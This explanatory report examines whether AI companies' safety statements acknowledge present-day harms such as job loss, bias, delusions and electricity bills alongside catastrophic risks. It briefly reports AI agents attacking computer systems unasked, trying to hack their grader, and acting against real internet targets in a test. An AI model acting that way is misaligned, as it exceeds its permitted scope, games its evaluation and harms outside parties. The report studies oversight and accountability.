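# Whether AI developers should acknowledge present-day harms alongside long-term risks in their public safety statements

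## What is the dispute about, and how did it begin?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also publish warnings about it. Their executives write essays on its dangers, and their staff publish safety rules, test results and research. Critics say these texts dwell on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause and admit only some of the harm AI already causes, often after outsiders have documented it. Defenders of the warnings reply that the future dangers are real and that nobody has to choose between the two subjects. The argument took its present form in the spring of 2023 and broke out again in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called within a single day for slower development of their own products.

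### The slowdown calls of September 2026

The pressure came first from employees of AI companies. In July 2026, workers at four companies asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops Claude. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces most of that month's alarm to Coxon's resignation.

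Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their most capable models, so that safety work can keep up. Two developments had persuaded him. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei granted that the incident hurt no one and cost little, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of development among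 companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

The other executives answered quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes an AI developer, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed ninety minutes later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction in the evening. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".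 Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

Writers who wanted more regulation of AI raised a different objection. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asked why three multibillionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. She considered whether they were trying to attract investment and pointed out that the people who profit from the AI boom would probably profit from spending on AI safety too, though she noted that AI shares had fallen during the scare. Whatever the executives believe, she argued, warnings about the end of humanity give them a "highly convenient" excuse for not addressing harms that people already know about. She found the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as people of different political loyalties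 were uniting against data centers and against AI in classrooms. She also objected to the idea that AI will either destroy life on Earth or save it. In her view, a public that accepts those as the only two outcomes stops paying attention to data centers and AI in war while the executives grow rich.

Berkowitz, a reporter with no stake in Lennard's argument, lends some support to her point about timing. He also observed that data centers had become unpopular and that members of Congress wanted to act, and suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. But the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that a resignation and an alarming security incident prompted the essay. Altman's decision to postpone a share sale is also hard to reconcile with a plan to attract money. Lennard's main claim is about effects rather than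 motives, so these doubts do not undermine it. However, she gives a reason to suspect those effects without measuring them.

Other critics made related but distinct charges. On the day of Lennard's column, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), held that insiders who warn of extinction are telling investors how important their work is. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), argued that exaggerated claims about AI themselves do damage, because they encourage armies and hospitals to rely on systems that are not ready. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, in the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk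 Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

The dispute continued into the autumn. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of the industry. According to its *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was still distinguishing real safety concerns that month from extinction claims she considers unsubstantiated.

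### Harms, risks and safety statements

A *present-day harm* is damage that AI systems or their production are already doing to identifiable people, groups or surroundings. A *long-term risk* is a possible future harm from more capable AI, up to human extinction. People use the term even for dangers they expect soon, so Amodei's hijacked internet counts as a long-term risk although he thought it possible within a year. *Existential risk* is a narrower term for human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. It would not include a botnet that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Hubinger's estimate is about existential risk.

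Some cases involve both present-day harms and long-term risks. The Hugging Face incident had already happened when Amodei wrote about it, but he used it mainly as a sign of worse to come. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people, which is both a present and a future danger.

Critics raise several kinds of present-day harm. Employers replace workers with AI or hire fewer of them. Automated decisions reproduce bias. In *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype*, Bender and Hanna point to wrongful arrests and to discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Chatbots state falsehoods as fact, and anyone can use them to produce misinformation cheaply. Long conversations with chatbots have reinforced some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts. People use image generators to make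 sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. Low-paid workers label training data and screen disturbing material. Data centers use large amounts of electricity and water. Writers and artists complain that companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. Many critics add surveillance and military use. Some of these harms are easier to prove than others. It is much harder to show that AI is the reason an employer never advertised a job than to prove harm from a deepfake, which has a victim and a file.

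A *public safety statement* is any text in which a company tells the public about the dangers of its AI, such as an executive's essay or a company's report on the risks of its models. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe dangers and responding to what it finds. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, behaviour and safeguards. Testing by the developer is called *first-party evaluation*, and testing by outsiders is called *third-party evaluation*. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be third parties with the same access as employees.

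*Societal-impact research* is the study of how AI affects work, opinion, wellbeing, fairness, the environment and institutions once people use it. Universities do much of this research, and AI companies do some of it.

Some disclosures are compulsory. Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a *prospectus*, called Form S-1 in the United States, with a section on risks to investors. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are *public benefit corporations*, which are US for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

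### What it means to accept a harm

To "accept" a harm can mean to concede that it exists or to tolerate it for the sake of something else. A company can do either without the other. It may concede that a feature hurts people and withdraw it, or it may know about the damage, say nothing and keep selling the product. Amodei uses the second kind of reasoning when he weighs AI's risks against its benefits, arguing that not building the technology would deprive humanity of those benefits or leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. A reader can reject that tradeoff and still give him credit for stating it openly.

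*Acknowledgement* is a company's statement about a harm, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a company runs a data center in a district where household electricity bills have gone up. The company and the figures are imaginary, but its statement could go as far as any of these steps:

1. It could happen. "Large data centers could raise electricity bills for households nearby."
2. It does happen. "In some districts they have raised bills."
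3. How often. "Bills rose in 12 of the 30 districts that have a large data center, by about $9 a month."
4. Our product contributes. "Our own site caused about a third of the increase in this district."
5. We tolerate it, for these reasons. "We could have run the site at half load until the new power line opened. That would have delayed our service by a year, and we judged the delay to be worse."
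6. This is the remedy. "From January we will pay households the difference."

The first step is easy for a company to take, since nearly anything could happen. But a company can mislead readers without lying if it writes "could" about something it knows is happening. From the third step on, a statement needs data, and for many harms only the company has the data. The steps are ordered by candour, and companies can skip some. Our imaginary firm might offer a remedy without an admission by paying into a relief fund for local households while denying any part in the increase.

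Real statements can reach the higher steps. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the one at OpenAI, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he committed his company to a countermeasure. That covers the fourth and sixth steps, for a kind of failure that bears on long-term risk. Critics complain that companies rarely go this far about bills, jobs or deepfakes.

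*Selective acknowledgement* means naming some known harms while leaving out others of similar weight. Anyone who makes this charge must show that people already knew of the missing harm and that it matters about as much as the harms in the text. The *distraction claim* is a separate claim that talk of long-term risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present-day harms.

### The letters of 2023

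In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited the paper "Stochastic Parrots", among other research, and Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on that paper were displeased. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired Gebru in 2020, when she co-led its ethical AI team, for writing the paper, which warned of the financial and environmental costs of large language models and of their tendency to promote racism. Google maintained that she had resigned.

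Gebru and her co-authors answered the letter within days. They objected that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and overlooked that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They asked for rules on transparency and accountability, and for protection of the workers. Amodei also thinks the pause was a poor idea at the time, but for a different reason. He wrote in September 2026 that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

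In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second text, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did Altman and other executives. It did not mention any harm AI was already causing.

The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", told Vice that the statement looked like "a media stunt". In her view, it made the technology seem more powerful than it was and drew attention away from actual harms, such as the pollution of the information ecosystem and the spread of bias. Bender and Hanna repeated the argument at length in Scientific American, where their article appeared in print as *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

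Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the most careful version of this argument in Undark. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely worried. But he argued that warning about a far-off threat is much easier for a company than repairing present damage, which takes staff and money and displeases shareholders. He also thought that warnings of doom make good marketing. He agreed that society can in theory attend to both problems, but said that money and attention are finite. He added that the signatories seemed to accept this limit by using the word "priority" in their statement.

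Calo also argued that the risk itself was low, because he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form hostile intentions or escape all containment. Three years later, a swarm of agents built on language models undermined that claim when it attacked outside targets unasked and tried to hack the program that was grading it. Calo's points about cost and attention do not depend on the risk being low.

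Some critics still wanted to discuss future dangers. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, argued for institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare society to deal with new ones as people learn more about them. It also called for giving more say to groups whose long-standing warnings about AI's effects on society had received little attention.

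Brauner and Chan (2023), volunteers who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, replied in TIME that August with *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They called the choice between present harms and extinction a false one because both have the same root causes. The technical cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. They gave the example of a program meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending to estimate need, and because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which leads companies and governments to deploy systems before checking them properly. If both causes persist, Brauner and Chan argued, more powerful systems will do the same kind of damage on a larger scale, and people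 may eventually lose control of them.

They proposed four remedies that would serve both purposes:

- democratic oversight of computing power and data
- independent audits of AI laboratories
- human control over critical decisions, with a ban on the riskiest uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on social impact, much of it public and outside the industry

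This is a good answer to the charge that the two concerns are incompatible, but it fits some harms better than others. A biased health program did not do what its designers wanted. A data center that drains a local water supply, or a model trained on a novelist's books without permission, may be working as its owner intended, so only the second root cause applies. Brauner and Chan also did not really address Calo's point about finite attention. They conceded that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, and hoped for cooperation. They were volunteers writing for themselves, so their description of present harms was not an acknowledgment by any company.

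### Sincerity, distraction and duty

In 2023 and again in 2026, people in this dispute often mixed up three questions: whether the companies are sincere, whether their talk of long-term risks distracts from present-day harms, and whether they owe the public an account of those harms.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest defence of the industry's sincerity, rejecting the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture as false. He writes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to these companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey would not persuade Ball, who argues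 in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate and that its members may have come to believe their own myth. But people who believe a myth are sincere, so Ball and Alexander disagree less about sincerity than they seem to.

Whether warnings about long-term risks distract from present-day harms depends on how they affect other people's attention, budgets and laws. A warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it crowds out other news. Calo thought most of the signatories were honest but the effect was harmful. Alexander's evidence about who believed what, and when, therefore cannot settle the question. Measuring the effects can help, and researchers have run experiments to do so.

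Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shows that what companies owe is a very different question from whether they are sincere. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, though he would not say the same of Altman or Musk. He still thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design its own oversight. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

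The argument for a duty to report present harms is that the company helped cause them and knows facts that the people affected cannot find out. These reasons would apply even if every executive were sincere and no warning about long-term risks had ever distracted anyone. A company can fairly reply that an essay about one danger does not deceive readers by omitting others, just as a leaflet on fire safety need not mention burglary. That reply is weaker when the company presents a document as a general account of a product's risks, so what it owes readers depends partly on what it has led them to think the document covers.

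## Which harms do companies' safety statements name?

Anyone can check the charge of selective acknowledgement against companies' published texts. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how the makers of popular chatbots describe safety to the public. The paper, presented at CHI, an academic conference on how people use computers, was one of the first systematic attempts to study such texts.

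### Seventy-five documents from three companies

De and colleagues chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by market share. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers, and Perplexity because they considered it a search engine. They searched each company's website for pages containing at least one of the words harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation or responsibility. They collected the top 25 results per company and screened out duplicates, broken pages, marketing and articles by outsiders. The final 75 documents comprised 38 updates on matters such as new policies and committees, 28 opinion or explanatory pieces, and 9 help pages and research documents. They finished collecting in July 2025.

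Their method, critical discourse analysis, examines how language makes a particular distribution of power look normal. De read a random selection of the documents and drafted a list of codes, or labels for passages, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". De and Lima then independently coded five more documents per company and revised the list, and they repeated this twice. De applied the final list to the whole set and added codes for style, such as metaphor. Finally, the team compared the codes across documents and looked for omissions as well as explicit statements.

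The researchers found that the companies talk a great deal about responsibility and assign it to many parties. OpenAI wrote of cooperation between policymakers and AI providers, and Anthropic invited researchers and industry partners to help. Google asked governments and civil society for guidance and warned users not to trust a system more than is warranted. The documents were vague about accountability, which the researchers define as the obligation to explain and justify actual harm, and did not make clear who would face consequences when a product hurt someone. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, arguing that the wrong rules might place blame unfairly, hold back innovation or even reduce safety.

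The companies described their own committees and testing rules and supported some outside regulation if it was narrow. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". Google said self-regulation and co-regulation worked best in the vast majority of cases, but conceded that leaving some transformative uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic.

The companies named bias, toxic output and misinformation as well as biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their makers, so the findings on risk do not fit the simplest version of the critics' complaint. But the companies presented all of these as things to anticipate, test for and reduce in a continuous cycle, drawing comparisons with nuclear power stations and test flights. Of the six steps of acknowledgement, such documents often include the warning and the remedy, but rarely the frequency of the harm or the product's part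 in it.

De and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only public documents from three companies and that their readings are interpretations that do not generalise. Another reader could judge some of the statements differently. For example, OpenAI wrote that it cannot predict every way people will abuse its technology. The researchers see such statements as leaving room for failure, which is fair, but OpenAI's statement is also true, and a company that claimed the opposite would deserve more criticism. The researchers also did not count how many documents mention each harm or compare the documents with an independent list of known harms, so the study cannot establish that the companies left out similarly serious harms. Their search would also have missed a page about jobs or electricity that used none of its seven terms.

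### What the safety frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks are much narrower than this mixed collection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for four dangers:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
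- AI systems with access to sensitive assets that could carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields, above all research on AI itself

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It says that other risks also matter and that it addresses them through its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, and its research on societal impacts.

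Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under its current policy, explains in an appendix why it covers only a few dangers. Anthropic lists its work elsewhere on child safety, political bias, suicide and self-harm, the encouragement of users' delusions, cyberattacks and effects on jobs. It then argues that concentrating on a few dangers will produce better safeguards than dividing its staff among many. It looks for a combination of high damage and high likelihood, a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies, and scenarios that seem plausible in light of history. It also prioritizes dangers that give little early warning.

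The early-warning criterion best justifies the framework's scope. A company can correct its model after the first hundred complaints about a biased answer, but it may have no chance to learn from the first engineered pandemic. The damage criterion gives less support. Anthropic refers to expected damage, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size and added up over all harms. A harm that is certain to occur therefore counts at its full size, and Anthropic does not publish calculations showing that job losses, for example, would cause less expected damage than the dangers it selected. The criterion about AI's role also counts against including harms with several causes, such as job cuts an employer makes because of AI, high interest rates and falling sales.

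Cyberattacks are the most surprising omission. Anthropic's August risk report gave them no chapter, rating or threshold, as the security blog ai.rud.is observed in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), yet they drove more of the report's changes than anything else. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, after removing the normal safeguards and allowing internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the open internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic used these events as evidence about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers would reject. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the company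 needs to deal with them in practice.

Other developers set similar limits in 2025. OpenAI's April Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition rules out many present-day harms, since lost jobs and biased decisions accumulate slowly and a company or government can often compensate the people affected. OpenAI also moved persuasion from the framework to other policies. Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework in September, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Meta's February framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's August framework covered malicious use and loss of control.

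None of these texts set a threshold for job loss, discrimination or electricity use. Companies often revise such rules. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, all focused on catastrophe.

The framework's narrow scope is not evidence of concealment, because Anthropic tells readers what it left out and where to find it. Adding copyright to rules about pandemics would not obviously improve them, either. The omission does have a practical consequence. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and a published analysis when a model crosses a threshold, but for nothing comparable when more users become delusional. Anthropic describes testing on Usage Policy topics with outside experts, which may catch such problems, but that is a different kind of commitment from a threshold announced in advance.

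### How Anthropic weighs benefits against risks

Another requirement in Anthropic's policy bears directly on present harms. Each risk report must explain whether the benefits of the company's work justify the risks it has identified, and if so why.

In February, Anthropic rated each of its catastrophic dangers, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It then described what it can do for the world as a leading AI company. It concluded that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities. It did not measure the risks and benefits in a common unit such as money or lives. Since it considered the risks low, the benefits did not have to be very large, and Anthropic acknowledged that its case would have to rely more on them if risks rose.

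The benefits it listed included Anthropic's discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofit organisations. More than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connections to scientific databases and literature in the previous 28 days. The company had also published techniques that other developers now use to make models safer, advised governments on risks and export controls, and released data on how AI might affect the economy and elections.

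Anthropic's test was lopsided because the only harms it counted were catastrophes. A discount for a charity counted in Anthropic's favour, but a conversation in which Claude deepens somebody's delusion did not count against the company. The test also included research on job losses as a benefit but left out the job losses themselves. Nobody could have objected to these omissions if Anthropic had called it a test of whether its benefits justify its catastrophic risks. But Anthropic called the test "societal", so a reader could easily think the company had weighed all of its effects on society.

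Anthropic could defend the omission by arguing that catastrophic dangers are much larger. In the August report it noted that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, according to thezvi. Few present harms from a single company's chatbot could approach that figure. But Anthropic believes the danger it is creating is much smaller than the one in this example, since it rates its own contribution as low after safeguards. When the expected catastrophic damage is that small, ordinary harms could affect the result, just as ordinary benefits do. Including them might well leave the conclusion unchanged, but readers cannot tell because Anthropic has not done the calculation.

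Anthropic's February risk report also had problems in how it assessed the risks it covered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the chapter on automated research with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating.

Anthropic then corrected a different rating in its second report, published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not worked from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off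 the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic used another model to search the old transcripts, and its staff read the 62 flagged ones that neither its own teams nor deliberate testing could explain. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company still raised February's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" and wrote that other problems of the same kind had become more likely.

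It also raised its rating for misalignment to "low" because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". These are frank admissions about its own conduct, with dates, numbers and a remedy. But in this disclosure it describes the contractors as people who might have misused a model. Critics of the industry worry about how the work affects the contractors, which a count of 133 million exchanges doesn't measure.

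The August verdict was the same as February's. Thezvi lists the benefits Anthropic claimed this time, including a delayed release of a model with dangerous hacking abilities, support for several safety laws, a refusal to cross its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and "engaging with risks of labor market disruption". He sees some merit in several of these claims but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether its own existence is worthwhile. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an external review of the report, which would let outsiders check the reasoning, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not done so.

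### What executives write about jobs and energy

Executives' essays have no fixed scope, so they are a better test of whether AI leaders ignore near-term harm. AI leaders do not ignore the harm to jobs. Amodei devoted one of the five main parts of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, to economic disruption. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and wrote that there was a decent possibility that AI would cause a great deal of it despite everyone's efforts. He thought this might be intrinsic to a technology that imitates human thinking so broadly.

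He also said governments should track displacement with data that companies do not have, and could insure workers against having to take lower-paid jobs, give employers tax incentives to avoid layoffs, and pay for training. He suggested a basic income if demand for labour fell permanently, perhaps funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Since he was willing to propose taxing his own industry, he was probably not trying to hide the problem.

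But nearly all of this concerns the future. Amodei took job losses seriously in the essay, but he did not say whether he thought they had begun, or estimate how many people had already lost work because of AI in general or Claude in particular. He came closest to describing Anthropic's part when he explained that it helps customers find new sources of revenue, so that they do not focus only on cutting costs, which he conceded "often means reducing the workforce".

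Amodei devoted a single paragraph to energy. He wrote that AI companies should absorb any increases in electricity rates that data centers cause and that Anthropic had pledged to do so. Anthropic takes the same position elsewhere on its website, where it also argues for faster permits for power plants and transmission lines. Its pledge to pay is more than most critics would expect. Amodei then described hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. This may be true of some opponents, but he offered no evidence for it, and he treated complaints about bills, water or noise as symptoms of something else.

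In the same essay, Amodei's idea of public safety affects what he proposes to regulate. He wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a release only on those grounds. His section on public safety does not discuss discrimination, sexual deepfakes or the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users, although he compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, whose regulators spend much of their time on ordinary injuries. In June, Anthropic (2026) used similar limits in a framework for governments that concentrates on catastrophic risks. Amodei wanted the restriction to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That is a good reason to define a regulator's powers carefully, but it doesn't explain why the definition should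 leave out harm to individual users.

Listing cyberattacks first also fits poorly with his company's framework, which has no threshold for them. In the essay he treated the danger as present and cited Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as proof that AI had become a matter of national security. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more open about Anthropic's failures but discussed the same kinds of risk.

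Altman told the US Congress in 2023 that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks". De and colleagues quote this remark as an example of companies judging their own products. In The Gentle Singularity, an essay of June 2025, he predicted that whole classes of jobs would go away and expected rapid growth in wealth to make new policies possible. He also stated that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. In August 2025, Google estimated that a typical text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours. These figures can help people judge the energy use of their own queries, but they don't show why electricity bills have risen for households near data centers. Hassabis supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which was about long-term risk.

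### How far each company goes

Companies make some of their most concrete admissions in reports on crime. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from the previous nine months in which people had misused its Claude models, and tried to measure how much more harm they had done with AI than they could have done without it. Critics who want a company to acknowledge its own contribution ask for this comparison. OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned, and Google's security researchers have described the misuse of Gemini since January 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI also went further than its safety framework would suggest, estimating that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate does not show whether the conversations helped or harmed those users.

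The table shows the furthest step each company reached on five harms in the statements described above. It omits Meta and xAI because a safety framework is too narrow to judge a whole company's candour by. A dash means that none of these statements covers the harm, though the company may have addressed it elsewhere.

| Present-day harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse | Our product contributes; remedies | Our product contributes; bans accounts | Our product contributes |
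| Job loss | Could happen; remedies proposed | Will happen, no figures | – |
| Self-harm and delusions | Could happen; safeguards research | How often users show signs of suicidal planning | – |
| Biased or false answers | Could happen | Could happen | Could happen; testing and feedback |
| Electricity use and bills | Could happen; pledge to cover rate increases | Use per query, no effect on bills | Use per query, no effect on bills |

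All three companies name some present-day harms, so the broadest criticism, that they name only distant catastrophes, is wrong. Anthropic names most of the harms that critics raise, and OpenAI has published a figure on suicidal conversations that few people outside the company could have produced. Critics have a stronger case that the companies discuss some harms in too little depth. The companies describe actual cases of criminal misuse, where someone else is the main wrongdoer, and their own products' part in them, but on jobs, bias and users' mental health they mostly offer only a warning, a forecast or a description of their research.

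The charge of selective acknowledgement applies to Anthropic most strongly in its cost-benefit test, which draws a conclusion about society while counting only catastrophic harms. De and colleagues make a better-supported criticism of OpenAI and Google, that they describe many duties and shared responsibilities without making clear who is accountable for an injury. Meta's and xAI's frameworks show that these companies also wrote narrow rules for severe dangers. To show that either company acknowledges harms selectively, a critic would have to find that it also omits present-day harms when it discusses its products more generally.

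## How do the companies publish research on societal impact, and how complete is it?

Anthropic's safety framework covers only catastrophes. For other dangers, it refers readers to other sources, including the company's societal-impact research. The other large developers also publish work on jobs, wellbeing and energy outside their safety frameworks. Such research can make up for a narrow safety statement only if researchers are free to study awkward subjects and publish what they find.

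### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026, Anthropic combined three research teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the company's models can do, the Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. The Institute's task is to tell the public what Anthropic learns while building its systems, and the company promised to report "candidly" on information that only a developer has.

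Anthropic's (2026) research agenda, published in May, covers four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, new threats and how society can withstand them, the effects of AI on the people and institutions that use it, and AI that speeds up research. The Institute drew up the agenda with staff from across the company and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so Anthropic chooses the questions, although it invites outside comments. Some of the answers could be bad for business. The Institute asks, for example, whether AI companies could slow the spread of AI in one industry at a time, much as a central bank uses interest rates to restrain inflation, and whether the public would benefit. It also asks how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior jobs in which they used to learn.

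None of the questions deals with the electricity and water that data centers use, the workers who label training data, the use of copyrighted work, or discrimination, which are among the harms critics raise most often. Anthropic has addressed some of these subjects elsewhere. In 2023 its Societal Impacts team published a study of discrimination in language models' decisions, and its public policy department handles the issue of electricity bills. But that department exists to advance positions the company already holds, so the public gets a pledge about bills instead of the data it might have had.

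Neither the launch announcement nor the agenda names anyone who can block a publication or promises that nobody can. Anthropic claims that the Institute will influence the company's decisions. In its clearest example of an effect on a release, the Institute's analysis of cyber threats informed Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in widely used software before attackers do. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team also turns its findings on wellbeing and reasoning into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. The new tests could bring those findings into system cards. This arrangement is still looser than the safety framework's thresholds.

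### The Economic Index and the study of Anthropic's own staff

The Institute's main regular publication is the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and tracks what people use Claude for. Anthropic samples anonymised conversations from its consumer app and its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, and has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from November 2025 and added five measures: how complex the task was, how much skill it took, whether it was for work, study or private life, how much the user left to Claude, and whether Claude succeeded.

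According to The Decoder, Anthropic halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after it took Claude's failures into account. A company that used its economists only for advertising would be unlikely to publish that. However, lowering an estimate of AI's benefits is not the same as acknowledging that it causes harm.

For the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations often enough to show how use changes by the hour, and reported the first results of a survey it launched in April. Anthropic explained that it previously could not see Claude's effects outside conversations. This is the index's main weakness as a record of harm. A transcript can show that a lawyer asked Claude to draft a contract, but not that the firm decided against hiring a junior lawyer as a result. A survey helps, although workers often cannot tell why an employer turned them down.

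In May the Institute also promised to release more detailed data more often. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard for the index still showed a last update of 26 June, though the company had published other economic research since then.

Some of that other research concerns the future. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers enter their own expectations of AI and see what those would mean for the US economy in 2030. If AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate, the model predicts unemployment within its historical range and flat or rising wages. If growth is faster than any in history, it predicts worse wages and job prospects for knowledge workers, even though society as a whole becomes far richer. Anthropic's *Economics* team also funds outside research.

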